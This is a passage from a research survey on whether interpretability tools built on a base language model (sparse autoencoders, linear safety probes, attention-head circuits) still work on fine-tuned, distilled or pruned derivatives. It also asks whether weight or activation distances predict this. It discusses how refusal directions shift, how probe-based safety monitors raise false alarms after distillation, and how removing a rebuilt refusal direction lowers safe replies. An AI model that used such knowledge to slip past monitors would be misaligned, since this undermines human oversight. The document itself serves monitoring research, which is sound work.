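In all four models, the shape changed fastest early in training, with the rate of change typically peaking within the first 20 steps. To check that this timing was real, the calculation was repeated with the checkpoints in shuffled order. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was more concentrated early on than it was after shuffling.

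Refusals of harmful prompts did not follow the same pattern. In the three pre-trained models, the refusal rate stayed at about 2–3% throughout, even though the models reorganised internally. In Phi-3, it rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

The refusal test was coarse, however. It used 60 prompts, so 2–3% is one or two replies, and a rise to 5% would have meant only one or two more. The models' next-token probabilities did change. Malhotra and colleagues measured the change between successive checkpoints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. In nine runs on three of the models, the outputs changed fastest either at the same checkpoint as the shape (four runs) or one checkpoint later (five runs). The checkpoints were five steps apart, which is too far apart to establish that representations change first. Of the three measures, only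 the refusal rate stayed flat, so a developer who tracked output divergence would have noticed a change.

It is less clear whether persistent homology adds much to simpler measures. The average position of the cloud, its variance and the mean distance between points also showed the early burst. In Gemma, some of these returned to their floor by about step 35, while the loop measure stayed high. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign of continuing reorganisation. But they also found that a cloud of random points of the same size and dimension contains about 238 loops, so many of the loops in real activations may carry no meaning. Small movements of the points would change these loops too, which could partly explain why the loop measure stayed high.

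Entropy, one summary of how clusters merge, also changed in different directions, falling in the three pre-trained models and rising in Phi-3. Whether a model has already been instruction-tuned may therefore affect how it responds to the same data, but Phi-3 was the only instruction-tuned model in the experiment, so something else about it could be the cause.

### Where in the network the change sits

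Most of these figures come from one or a few layers, and the choice of layer matters because fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared pre-trained models with their published instruction-tuned versions. It used Mistral 7B and the OLMo2 family, from 1B to 32B parameters, because their developers had released versions trained only by supervised fine-tuning, without later reinforcement learning.

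In OLMo2 32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. The calculation used 1,000 texts, with one averaged vector per text, and the standard CKA estimate, which is inflated by chance similarity. With that many texts, the expected CKA for random data with 4,096 dimensions is about 0.80. The chance level for real activations is probably lower, but the usable range is still much narrower than 0 to 1, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.94 is larger than it looks.

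The average activation also shifted between the two versions, by a distance of less than 1 in most layers and more than 12 in the last five. This kind of shift doesn't affect CKA, but it would affect a detector with a fixed cut-off.

Zhao and colleagues then compared activation change with weight change in OLMo2 13B. Layers whose weights had changed more had a lower cosine similarity between the two versions' activations (a correlation of −0.79). This is weak evidence that, among many derivatives, the ones with larger weight changes also have more altered activations. The weight changes came from a separate fine-tuning run on other data, not from the training that produced the instruction-tuned version. Weight change also rose with depth in that run, while activation similarity fell with depth in the instruction-tuned version, and any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate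 across the layers of a single model.

The amount of change in a layer was also a poor guide to its importance for the task. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the last fifth of the layers in one version of OLMo2 13B with those from the other, the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.002. Replacing the first fifth lowered it by 0.001, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are small enough to be noise, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires in pre-training, so one would not expect fine-tuning to affect it much. They also trained LoRA adapters on selected layers. Adapting only one middle fifth of OLMo2 7B gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapting every layer. Adapting only the last fifth of OLMo2 1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for adapting every layer.

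Billa used the control that equalises relative weight change across layers to test whether later layers change more simply because their weights receive larger updates. The result depended heavily on architecture. Later layers still mostly changed more in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, which run attention first in each layer and then feed the result to a second network. In models that run the two parts side by side on the same input, the pattern survived in only 2 of 8 cases. Billa measured the pattern by the slope at which Procrustes distance rises from the first layer to the last. For Pythia 160M, a side-by-side model trained to predict ordinary text, the slope was 0.131 under normal training and 0.000 under the control.

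The contrast between architectures did not last at larger sizes. Under the same control, Pythia 1.4B had a slope of 0.265, while the slope of OPT, a model of the other type, fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion. The same relative weight change can therefore produce quite different patterns of activation change depending on the model's design and size, and a threshold set on small models might not carry over to larger ones.

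CKA and Procrustes distance disagreed much less. Billa found that, under normal training, they agreed in all 190 runs on whether change increased towards the output. This agreement covers only the direction of the trend, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Similar weight change, very different outputs

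Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, held the size of the weight change roughly constant and varied where the change occurred. A LoRA adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix. They fixed A at random values, started B at zero, and let training change only a few of B's entries. They chose these entries either at random or by taking those with the strongest gradients over 50 training examples, with strength measured by the size of the average gradient or by the average squared gradient.

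The weight measure was the norm of the trained entries, those of B, multiplied by the adapter's scaling factor. This is a reasonable stand-in for the norm of the full change because A was fixed at random values. Its rows are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the norm of BA is close to a constant times the norm of B. The output measures were KL divergence and the overlap between the two models' 25 most likely next tokens, comparing each trained model with its starting model on 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

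Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above their average. It started from pre-trained Qwen2.5 models.

| Qwen2.5 model | KL from start, random entries | KL from start, selected entries | MATH accuracy at start | Accuracy, random entries | Accuracy, selected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.283–0.324 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 42.2–43.6% |
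| 3B | 0.012 | 0.240–0.339 | 50.6% | 51.0% | 60.4–63.2% |
| 7B | 0.008 | 0.145–0.154 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8–76.0% |

The ranges cover both ways of selecting entries. Sehanobish and Lovering report similar weight change for the random and selected versions, but KL divergence was 18 to 81 times higher for the selected ones. A threshold on weight distance would not have separated the two, while a threshold on KL divergence could have. The accuracy figures come from whichever saved checkpoint scored best on the test itself, which slightly inflates them for all the trained versions and could explain the small gains from random entries.

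The explanation lies in how updates accumulate. Under supervised fine-tuning, gradients from successive training steps in the same models pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.61 and 0.85. Under GRPO they were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.04, so most of the movement cancelled out and only the entries pushed consistently the same way changed usefully. The choice of entries mattered much less under supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on Alpaca's everyday instructions, averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks with random entries, about 62% with selected ones and 62.4% with a full adapter, up from 53.0% before training. The relation between weight distance and behaviour therefore depends on the training method, which cannot be determined from a distance computed on the final weights.

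This is the clearest case here of a few trained values having a large effect. For the 1.5B model, Sehanobish and Lovering trained 10,000 of about 20 million adapter entries, or 0.05%, and matched a full adapter's accuracy. They cite work by Morris and colleagues in which reinforcement learning succeeded with as few as 13 trainable parameters on models that already followed instructions. The number of altered weights would be far larger than the number of trained values, though, because the change is BA, so each entry of B adds a multiple of a whole row of A to a whole row of the weight matrix.

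The experiment also restricted the update to a few entries by design, so it does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves most weights untouched. It does not show a small update changing behaviour outside the training task either, because the models were trained on mathematics and the tests reported with the divergence figures are also mathematics. The divergence is measured only on the text of each problem, not on the model's answer, so it may understate the difference in replies.

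In the Qwen models, between 70% and 98% of the selected entries were in the first five layers. But when Sehanobish and Lovering converted each layer's activations into next-token predictions, the difference from the starting model was greatest in the later layers. Measuring weights would therefore show the most change near the beginning of the network, while measuring activations would show it near the end, for the same training run. Two models could also reach nearly the same accuracy with different outputs. In the 1.5B case, the full adapter scored 41.4% and one of the selected versions 42.2%, yet the KL divergence between them was 0.161, more than half the divergence between that selected version and the starting model.

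### Which measures moved

| Study and models | Weights | Activations | Next-token probabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra, Gemma 3 1B | Not reported | Raw cosine stayed at or above 0.960; latent cosine fell to as low as 0.557 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Malhotra and colleagues, three pre-trained models | Not reported | Shape changed, fastest early in training | Changed at about the same time, where compared | Refusals stayed at 2–3% |
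| Malhotra and colleagues, Phi-3 mini | Not reported | Shape changed, fastest early in training | Changed at about the same time | Refusals rose to 8–40% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo2 | Changed most in later layers, in a separate run | CKA above 0.98 to layer 56 of the 32B model, then about 0.94 at the end | Not reported | MMLU moved by 0.003 or less when layers were swapped (13B) |
| Billa, with equalised updates | Same relative change in each layer at every step | Later layers changed more in some models and not in others | Not reported | Not reported |
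| Sehanobish and Lovering, random entries | Similar norm to selected entries | Little change in the predictions read from them | KL of 0.004–0.012 | MATH accuracy rose by 0.4–1.6 points |
| Sehanobish and Lovering, selected entries | Similar norm to random entries | Predictions read from later layers changed most | KL of 0.145–0.339 | MATH accuracy rose by 9.8–26.2 points |

No study has a value in every column. None trained a crosscoder, so the share of common latents is missing for all of them. The studies also used different models, texts and layers, so one cannot pool their results to estimate how well one distance predicts another.

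More importantly, none of the studies tested whether a finding about the starting model still held after training. Chopra came closest, because the autoencoders were built on the starting model. But a change in which latents fire could mean that the autoencoder is correctly reporting new activity, or that it has begun to mislabel what it reads. Telling these apart would require checking whether, for example, a latent labelled "refusal" still fires on refusals in the fine-tuned model. Similarly, Malhotra and colleagues' Phi-3 runs show that refusals became more frequent, but not whether the direction that controlled refusal before training still did so afterwards.

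## Direct tests of base-model tools on derived models

The experiments in the last section measured how far models moved but did not check whether any finding about the starting model still held. A transfer test checks this for a particular tool. The researcher builds the tool on the base model and applies it unchanged to a derived model. Comparing its performance on the two models shows whether the tool has got worse, and comparing it with a new tool built on the derived model shows how much retraining would help.

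Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits from base models on models derived from them, and in most cases the tool kept most of its performance. Few also measured the distance between the two models, so there is much less evidence on whether distance predicts transfer than on whether tools transfer.

### Dictionaries and the similarity of activations

A dictionary transfers well if it reconstructs the derivative's activations about as accurately as a dictionary trained on the derivative. One measure, loss recovered, is based on how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces a layer's activations. A score of 100% means no damage, and 0% means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites an early test on the chat version of Mistral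 7B, in which an SAE dictionary trained on the pre-trained version scored 98.85% and one trained on the chat version scored 99.01%.

This scale makes both dictionaries look better than they are. The chat model's average loss was 1.70 with its own activations and 10.37 with zeros, so the scores correspond to losses of about 1.80 with the old dictionary and 1.79 with the new one. The old dictionary was almost as good as the new one, but both noticeably increased the loss. The researchers also excluded the activations that were far longer than the rest, because the old dictionary reconstructed them badly. These made up fewer than 1% of activations, and many occurred at the token that marks the start of a text. Training the old dictionary on 5 million more tokens fixed this, whereas training a new dictionary took 800 million.

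The same approach failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. The chat model's weights differed from the base's by an unusually large amount compared with other fine-tuned models. This suggests that weight change might predict transfer, but it is a single case, and the weight difference was used to explain the failure after it happened.

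Another informal experiment, on Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics and Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, compared activations before testing the dictionaries. The arrows in the table run from the base model to the derived model.

| | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the two models' activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Share of variance the base dictionary explains | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
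| Loss added by using the reconstruction | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations across the two models | 0.958 | 0.39 |

A negative share of variance explained means that the reconstruction was further from the true activations than their average was. The cosine therefore gave the right indication in both cases. But the pairs also differ in other ways. The Gemma dictionary came from the pre-trained model, while the Python model came from the instruction-tuned one, so two rounds of training separated them. Almost any distance measure would have ranked the two cases correctly, because one was mild and the other extreme.

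Even in the Gemma pair, the activations of about 10% of the sampled latents correlated above 0.8 across the two models. Some findings about individual latents might therefore still hold in a model where the dictionary as a whole is useless, although such a small group could also be noise.

### Different latents on the same tokens

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of pre-trained and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths in each pre-trained model, then measured the share of variance their reconstructions left unexplained.

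Switching from pre-training text to chat conversations, with the model unchanged, raised this share by about 5%. Switching from the pre-trained model's activations to the chat model's added another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than from how far chat training moved the model. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens. The Qwen pairs lost very little, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

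Galichin and colleagues did not compare activation similarity with reconstruction loss pair by pair, so these six pairs cannot show whether one predicts the other. They did argue that similar activations are not the whole reason why dictionaries transfer. They ran both models of each pair on the same 10 million tokens and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which was about 13% to 17% of them. On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error with the distance between the two models:

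ER = ‖h_chat − SAE(h_chat)‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

A ratio below 1 means the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio, which is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active per token, the models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at a ratio of 0.5.

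They call this pattern feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still describes the chat model reasonably well but uses different latents. The ratios probably exaggerate the drift for two reasons. The researchers picked the tokens on which the models differed most. Also, a dictionary that keeps only the 100 strongest latents can swap many of them after a small shift in scores, as in the threshold example in the last section.

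Their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence because it includes interventions. For each model, they ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the top-ranked latents.

| | 64 latents chosen on the base model | 64 latents chosen on the chat model |
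|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | under 5% | about 50% |

Only five latents appeared in both sets. Someone who studied the base model, listed the latents that respond to harmful requests and monitored those in the chat model would have missed nearly all of the latents useful for controlling refusal. The dictionary transferred with a loss of 7% to 9%, but checking reconstruction quality alone would not have shown that a finding made with it failed to transfer.

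Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts. The pre-trained model has no chat format, so the researchers read its activations at a newline after the request, while they read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template.

### A dictionary on a model with half its weights removed

Pruning changes a model without training it, so it separates the effect of a change's size from the effect of what a model learns. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half of the main weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to zero using Wanda, a method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

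At layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the main activations, compared with 88.3% for a dictionary trained on the pruned model. For attention outputs, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%. The gap was wider for the per-token network (63.1% and 75.0%), but the paper lists a different baseline loss for the original dictionary in that comparison, so they may not be comparable. Another test measured whether changing the latents for one attribute, such as a city's country, leaves other attributes unchanged. On the main activations, the original dictionary did worse than the new one for three attributes of cities and better for three attributes of Nobel laureates.

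Gupte and colleagues do not report the distance between the original and pruned models, but one can estimate a minimum. If the weights follow a normal distribution, zeroing the half with the smallest magnitudes removes about 7% of the squared norm, a relative weight change of 27%, and zeroing any other half changes the weights more. A dictionary can therefore still work after a relative weight change of more than a quarter, at least when the pruned weights matter little. A threshold on weight change would need to distinguish this case from Gemma v1 2B's chat training, which made the dictionary fail.

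### Probes on chat and reasoning models

A probe reads only one property, so it could still work after changes that damage a dictionary. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this with questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They trained linear probes to predict a pre-trained model's answers, true or not, from its activations on a neutral sentence naming the occupation, country or person. They then applied the probes to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B, and compared the predictions with the chat models' answers when jailbroken (tricked into answering).

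Many of the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model, especially for countries. They did significantly worse in some cases, mostly for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases the chat model's own probe was also poor, so the property may have been hard to read. The chat model's jailbroken answers may also differ from the base's answers, so a probe could miss the new answers even if the representation had not moved. Shrivastava and Holtzman's comparison does not include a distance between the models.

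Tsatsos measured both distance and transfer using four pre-trained models and two derivatives of each, the developer's own chat version and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. The reasoning models count as derivatives here because DeepSeek started from the base's weights and trained them further on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger R1 model. Tsatsos trained each probe on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words (for example, killing a Python process and killing a person). Each probe was tested on types of prompt it had not seen.

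The distance was the angle between the base model's safety direction and the derived model's. The safety direction runs from a model's average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. The table gives this angle and three AUC scores.

| Base model | Derivative | Angle | Old probe on base | Old probe on derivative | New probe on derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
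| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

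The old probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, drawn mostly from OR-Bench and never used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Retraining would have raised AUC on XSTest by 0.006 to 0.033.

Tsatsos sees no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC, although their correlation across the eight pairs is about −0.78, with larger angles going with smaller gains. But the chat models, which rotated less, were also easier to probe in general, as the last column shows. The gap between the old probe and a new one on the same derivative has a correlation of only about 0.15 with the angle, so the angle is almost no help in predicting how much of the available accuracy the old probe misses. No probe failed in any of the eight pairs, so these data can't show whether a much larger angle would predict failure.

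An earlier run included models that other researchers had trained from the same bases using only reinforcement learning. These models' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their bases, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos dropped them because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

### Why a probe can ignore rotation

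A probe's score is *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is the probe's weight vector and *b* is a constant. If an activation moves at right angles to *w*, the score does not change, however far the activation moves. The safety direction can therefore rotate a long way without reducing the probe's accuracy.

Suppose that the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one is (2, 0), that each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the probe's score is the first coordinate. If each group's scores are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation. Three derived models might change this AUC in different ways.

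| | Difference between averages | Angle from base | *d* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 0) | 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Derivative that gains a second component | (2, 1.15) | 30° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Derivative that turns without growing | (1.73, 1) | 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Derivative whose scores spread twice as widely | (2, 0) | 0° | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Two of the derivatives have rotated by the same angle, but the probe loses accuracy on only one of them. It loses the most accuracy on the derivative with no rotation, because that model's two groups now overlap more along *w*. The angle can therefore overstate or understate the probe's loss of accuracy.

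The third row shows the case where rotation is the only cause of the loss. The probe then keeps a fraction of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle. At 30° it keeps 87%, which lowers the AUC by only 0.03. At 60° it would keep half, and the AUC would fall to 0.76. The rotations Tsatsos measured are in the range where the expected loss is small.

In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, which is 6 to 16 percentage points more than the cosine predicts. This is consistent with part of the rotation being in directions that the probe does not use. But the comparison covers only four models, and in the chat models the difference was positive for two families and negative for the other two.

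The angle is also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The angle also depends on how the dimensions are scaled. Tsatsos first divided each dimension by its spread in the base model. Without this step, the cosine between the Qwen2.5-Math 7B base and its distilled version ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts and layers used, because a few very large dimensions dominated it.

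### False alarms and thresholds that do not carry over

AUC measures only whether unsafe prompts tend to score higher than safe ones. A working monitor also needs a cut-off above which it flags a prompt. On the base models, the four base-model probes at their default cut-off flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes and cut-off flagged 38% to 68%, although the AUC on OR-Bench had changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction.

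A shift in scores would explain this. If distillation added 1 to every score, the ranking of prompts and the AUC would stay the same, but more prompts would cross the cut-off. The angle between safety directions would also stay the same, because adding the same vector to every activation does not change the difference between the two averages. A developer who reuses a probe therefore has to reset its cut-off on the derivative, even if the probe still ranks prompts well.

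Changing the prompts while keeping the same model reduced detection even more. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The probes also relied partly on wording. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base-model probes. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. A transferred probe may look robust partly because it responds to alarming language, which there is no reason to expect a derived model to represent differently. Tsatsos also gave the chat models raw prompts without their usual conversation format, so the probes' accuracy could differ in ordinary use.

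### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

Researchers can test a circuit in the same way, by checking whether the components that perform a task in the base model also perform it in the derived model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) does this for entity tracking, a task in which the model is given a list of objects in labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F...") and must output the contents of a particular box.

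They looked for the circuit among Llama 7B's attention heads, the units within each attention layer that separately move information between tokens. They replaced the signal between two heads with the signal from a scrambled version of the task, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Working backwards from the output, they collected 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. The circuit finds the position of the box in the text and passes it to a group of heads that look up the object there.

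The 72-head circuit was tested by replacing the output of every other head with that head's average output and measuring accuracy on 500 tasks. The same 72 heads were tested, without adjustment, in three derivatives of Llama 7B.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
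| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero, so the base model's circuit matters in all three derived models. Inserting activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama 7B improved its accuracy. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

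The share of accuracy kept is less impressive for the two arithmetic models than it looks, because Llama 7B's own accuracy of 0.66 is already 80% of their 0.82. A circuit that had gained nothing from fine-tuning would still score 80%. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, but the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of those points, and the rest depend on other heads. The researchers also searched these two models for circuits from scratch and found 175 heads in each, roughly containing the original 72. They concluded that fine-tuning had added components. The number of heads depends partly on where the search stops, so the increase from 72 to 175 is not an exact measure of growth.

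These results don't include a measure of the distance between the models. In the one comparison of training methods, the model trained with LoRA and the one trained without it kept almost the same share of the old circuit.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, draw a stronger conclusion from simpler, synthetic tasks. They report that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes a capability appear to have changed or gone. The model begins to use the hidden capability again after a few further training steps on a task that needs it.

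If the same is true of large models, it could explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct gave more harmful answers after training on everyday instructions. Findings about what a model can do would survive fine-tuning, while findings about what it will not do could easily stop holding. A measure of distance from the base model would have to detect the wrapper, which may be a small part of the total change.

### Refusal circuits that depend on the training method

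Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found much less continuity. They used three methods to train pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and ORPO, which trains the model to prefer an approved reply to a rejected one.

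In all three model families, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning was one attention head in layer 30, which suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the per-token network in layer 31, which promoted refusal. ORPO spread the effect across many per-token networks. In Qwen3, per-token networks dominated under all three methods.

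The same intervention also affected models derived from the same base by different amounts. Nguyen and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction to its activations, in the layers where that direction was largest. In Gemma, this cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points in the model trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the one trained without it.

Some of these differences may be noise. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was unstable for supervised fine-tuning and ORPO (rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39) but stable for reasoning (0.93). Two runs of the same Gemma model gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The ORPO model was also trained on a different selection of data, because ORPO needs pairs of replies.

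The experiment also provides limited evidence about transfer, because Nguyen and colleagues compared derivatives with one another and did not test a circuit from the base model on any of them. Still, if derivatives of the same base refuse through different components, a finding about the base's refusal circuit is unlikely to hold for all of them.

### Reused mechanisms or new ones

Some of these results suggest that fine-tuning reuses what the base model already has, while others suggest it builds something new. Galichin and colleagues take the first view. They cite Wang and colleagues, who found that training on harmful data strengthened "misaligned persona" features already present in the base model, and Ward and colleagues, who found that the direction behind a reasoning model's habit of going back over its steps is present in a base model. Evidence for the second view includes the larger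 circuits in the arithmetic models, the refusal circuits that vary with the training method, and the chat-specific latents that crosscoders find.

Each study's method biases it towards one answer. A dictionary trained on the base model can express a derivative's activations only in terms of the base's concepts, so anything new ends up in the reconstruction error or is poorly matched to a base concept. In the refusal experiment, the 64 latents chosen on the chat model reached a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of its squared length unexplained. The intervention shows that the explained part is enough to control refusal in most cases, but the rest could be new or spread over many more old latents. Galichin and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning shifts existing features rather than creating new ones therefore goes further than their evidence. A crosscoder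 has the opposite weakness, since it can label an old concept as new.

The choice of behaviour matters at least as much. Llama 7B could already track entities, and arithmetic training improved that ability, so training could keep an existing circuit. The pre-trained models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment mostly did not refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 65.5% of the harmful prompts in one test before training, and with between 1.2% and 34.3% afterwards, depending on the method. When training has to create most of a behaviour, different methods can more easily produce it in different ways, even if they all draw on the pre-trained model's knowledge of what is harmful.

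The most plausible reading is that fine-tuning keeps most of the base model's concepts and many of its circuits, and changes or adds to the parts that connect them to the behaviour being trained. If so, findings about what a base model represents are safer to reuse than findings about how it uses those representations, especially for behaviours such as refusal that developers train on purpose. This reading generalises from a handful of tasks in models of at most 32 billion parameters.

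### Why distance tracked some outcomes and not others

Activation similarity matched how well dictionaries transferred on two pairs of models, but the angle of the safety direction did not match how well probes transferred on eight pairs. This difference is partly explained by how much of the activation each tool uses. A dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation, so movement in any direction can make it less accurate, and overall cosine similarity is a reasonable summary of the risk. A probe reads a single direction, so most of the movement captured by a general distance measure doesn't affect it.

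The two studies also differ in their range of outcomes. The dictionary comparison included a severe failure, which made the distance look useful as a predictor. Every probe in Tsatsos's study worked, so that study cannot show whether distance predicts failure. A validation study would need both model pairs where the tools work and pairs where they fail, and its design would have to settle how many of each.

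The result also depends on how a study measures success. Shifting all activations by the same amount raises reconstruction error but leaves AUC unchanged. The distilled models' probes transferred when judged by AUC, but they flagged a larger share of benign prompts at a fixed cut-off. A measure of distance between the models could predict one of these outcomes and miss the other.

None of these studies compared a fine-tuned model's distance from its base with the share of the base model's circuit that survived. Nguyen and colleagues measured angles between refusal directions but had no transferred circuit to compare them with.

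A better predictor of whether a probe transfers would measure change only along the probe's direction, including the shift and spread of the scores. Computing it would require labelled prompts and the derived model's activations on them, which are enough to test the probe itself with one more dot product per prompt. Tsatsos accordingly recommends measuring transfer directly instead of inferring it from the similarity of directions. The angle between safety directions also requires labels, and a distance saves work over testing the probe only if it can be computed without them.

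## Thresholds already used to decide that a model has changed

None of the transfer studies sets a distance beyond which a developer should stop trusting a base model's tools. Existing cut-offs for the difference between two models were designed for other decisions. Researchers use some of them to work out whether one model descends from another, and the European Commission uses one to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model.

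Researchers need tests of model lineage because many developers don't document where their models came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their parentage. A company may fine-tune someone else's model and claim to have trained its own, which can breach the licence. Lineage also matters for tracing which models inherited a flaw found in a base model.

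### Similar activations as evidence of descent

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used linear CKA, the activation similarity score that ignores rotation, to test whether one model was derived from another. They ran 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, through Llama 2 7B and a range of other models. At layer 18, models derived from Llama 2 averaged a CKA of 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.222.

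The paper proposes no cut-off and reports no error rates, although its main table shades scores in three bands with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the paper is about how little the score falls when someone modifies the model. The table below gives its results for six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, along with the cosine similarity between each version's weights and the base model's.

| Derivative | Tokens of further training | CKA with Llama 2 7B | Cosine between weights |
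|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9979 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.0250 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.0127 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.0105 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.0098 |

Llemma had 140,000 times as much further training as the finance model, yet its CKA with the base is slightly higher. CKA also stayed above 0.92 for versions that the researchers trained further after removing whole units, and it remained high when they removed up to 90% of the parameters. Reordering or rescaling the activations left it at exactly 1.

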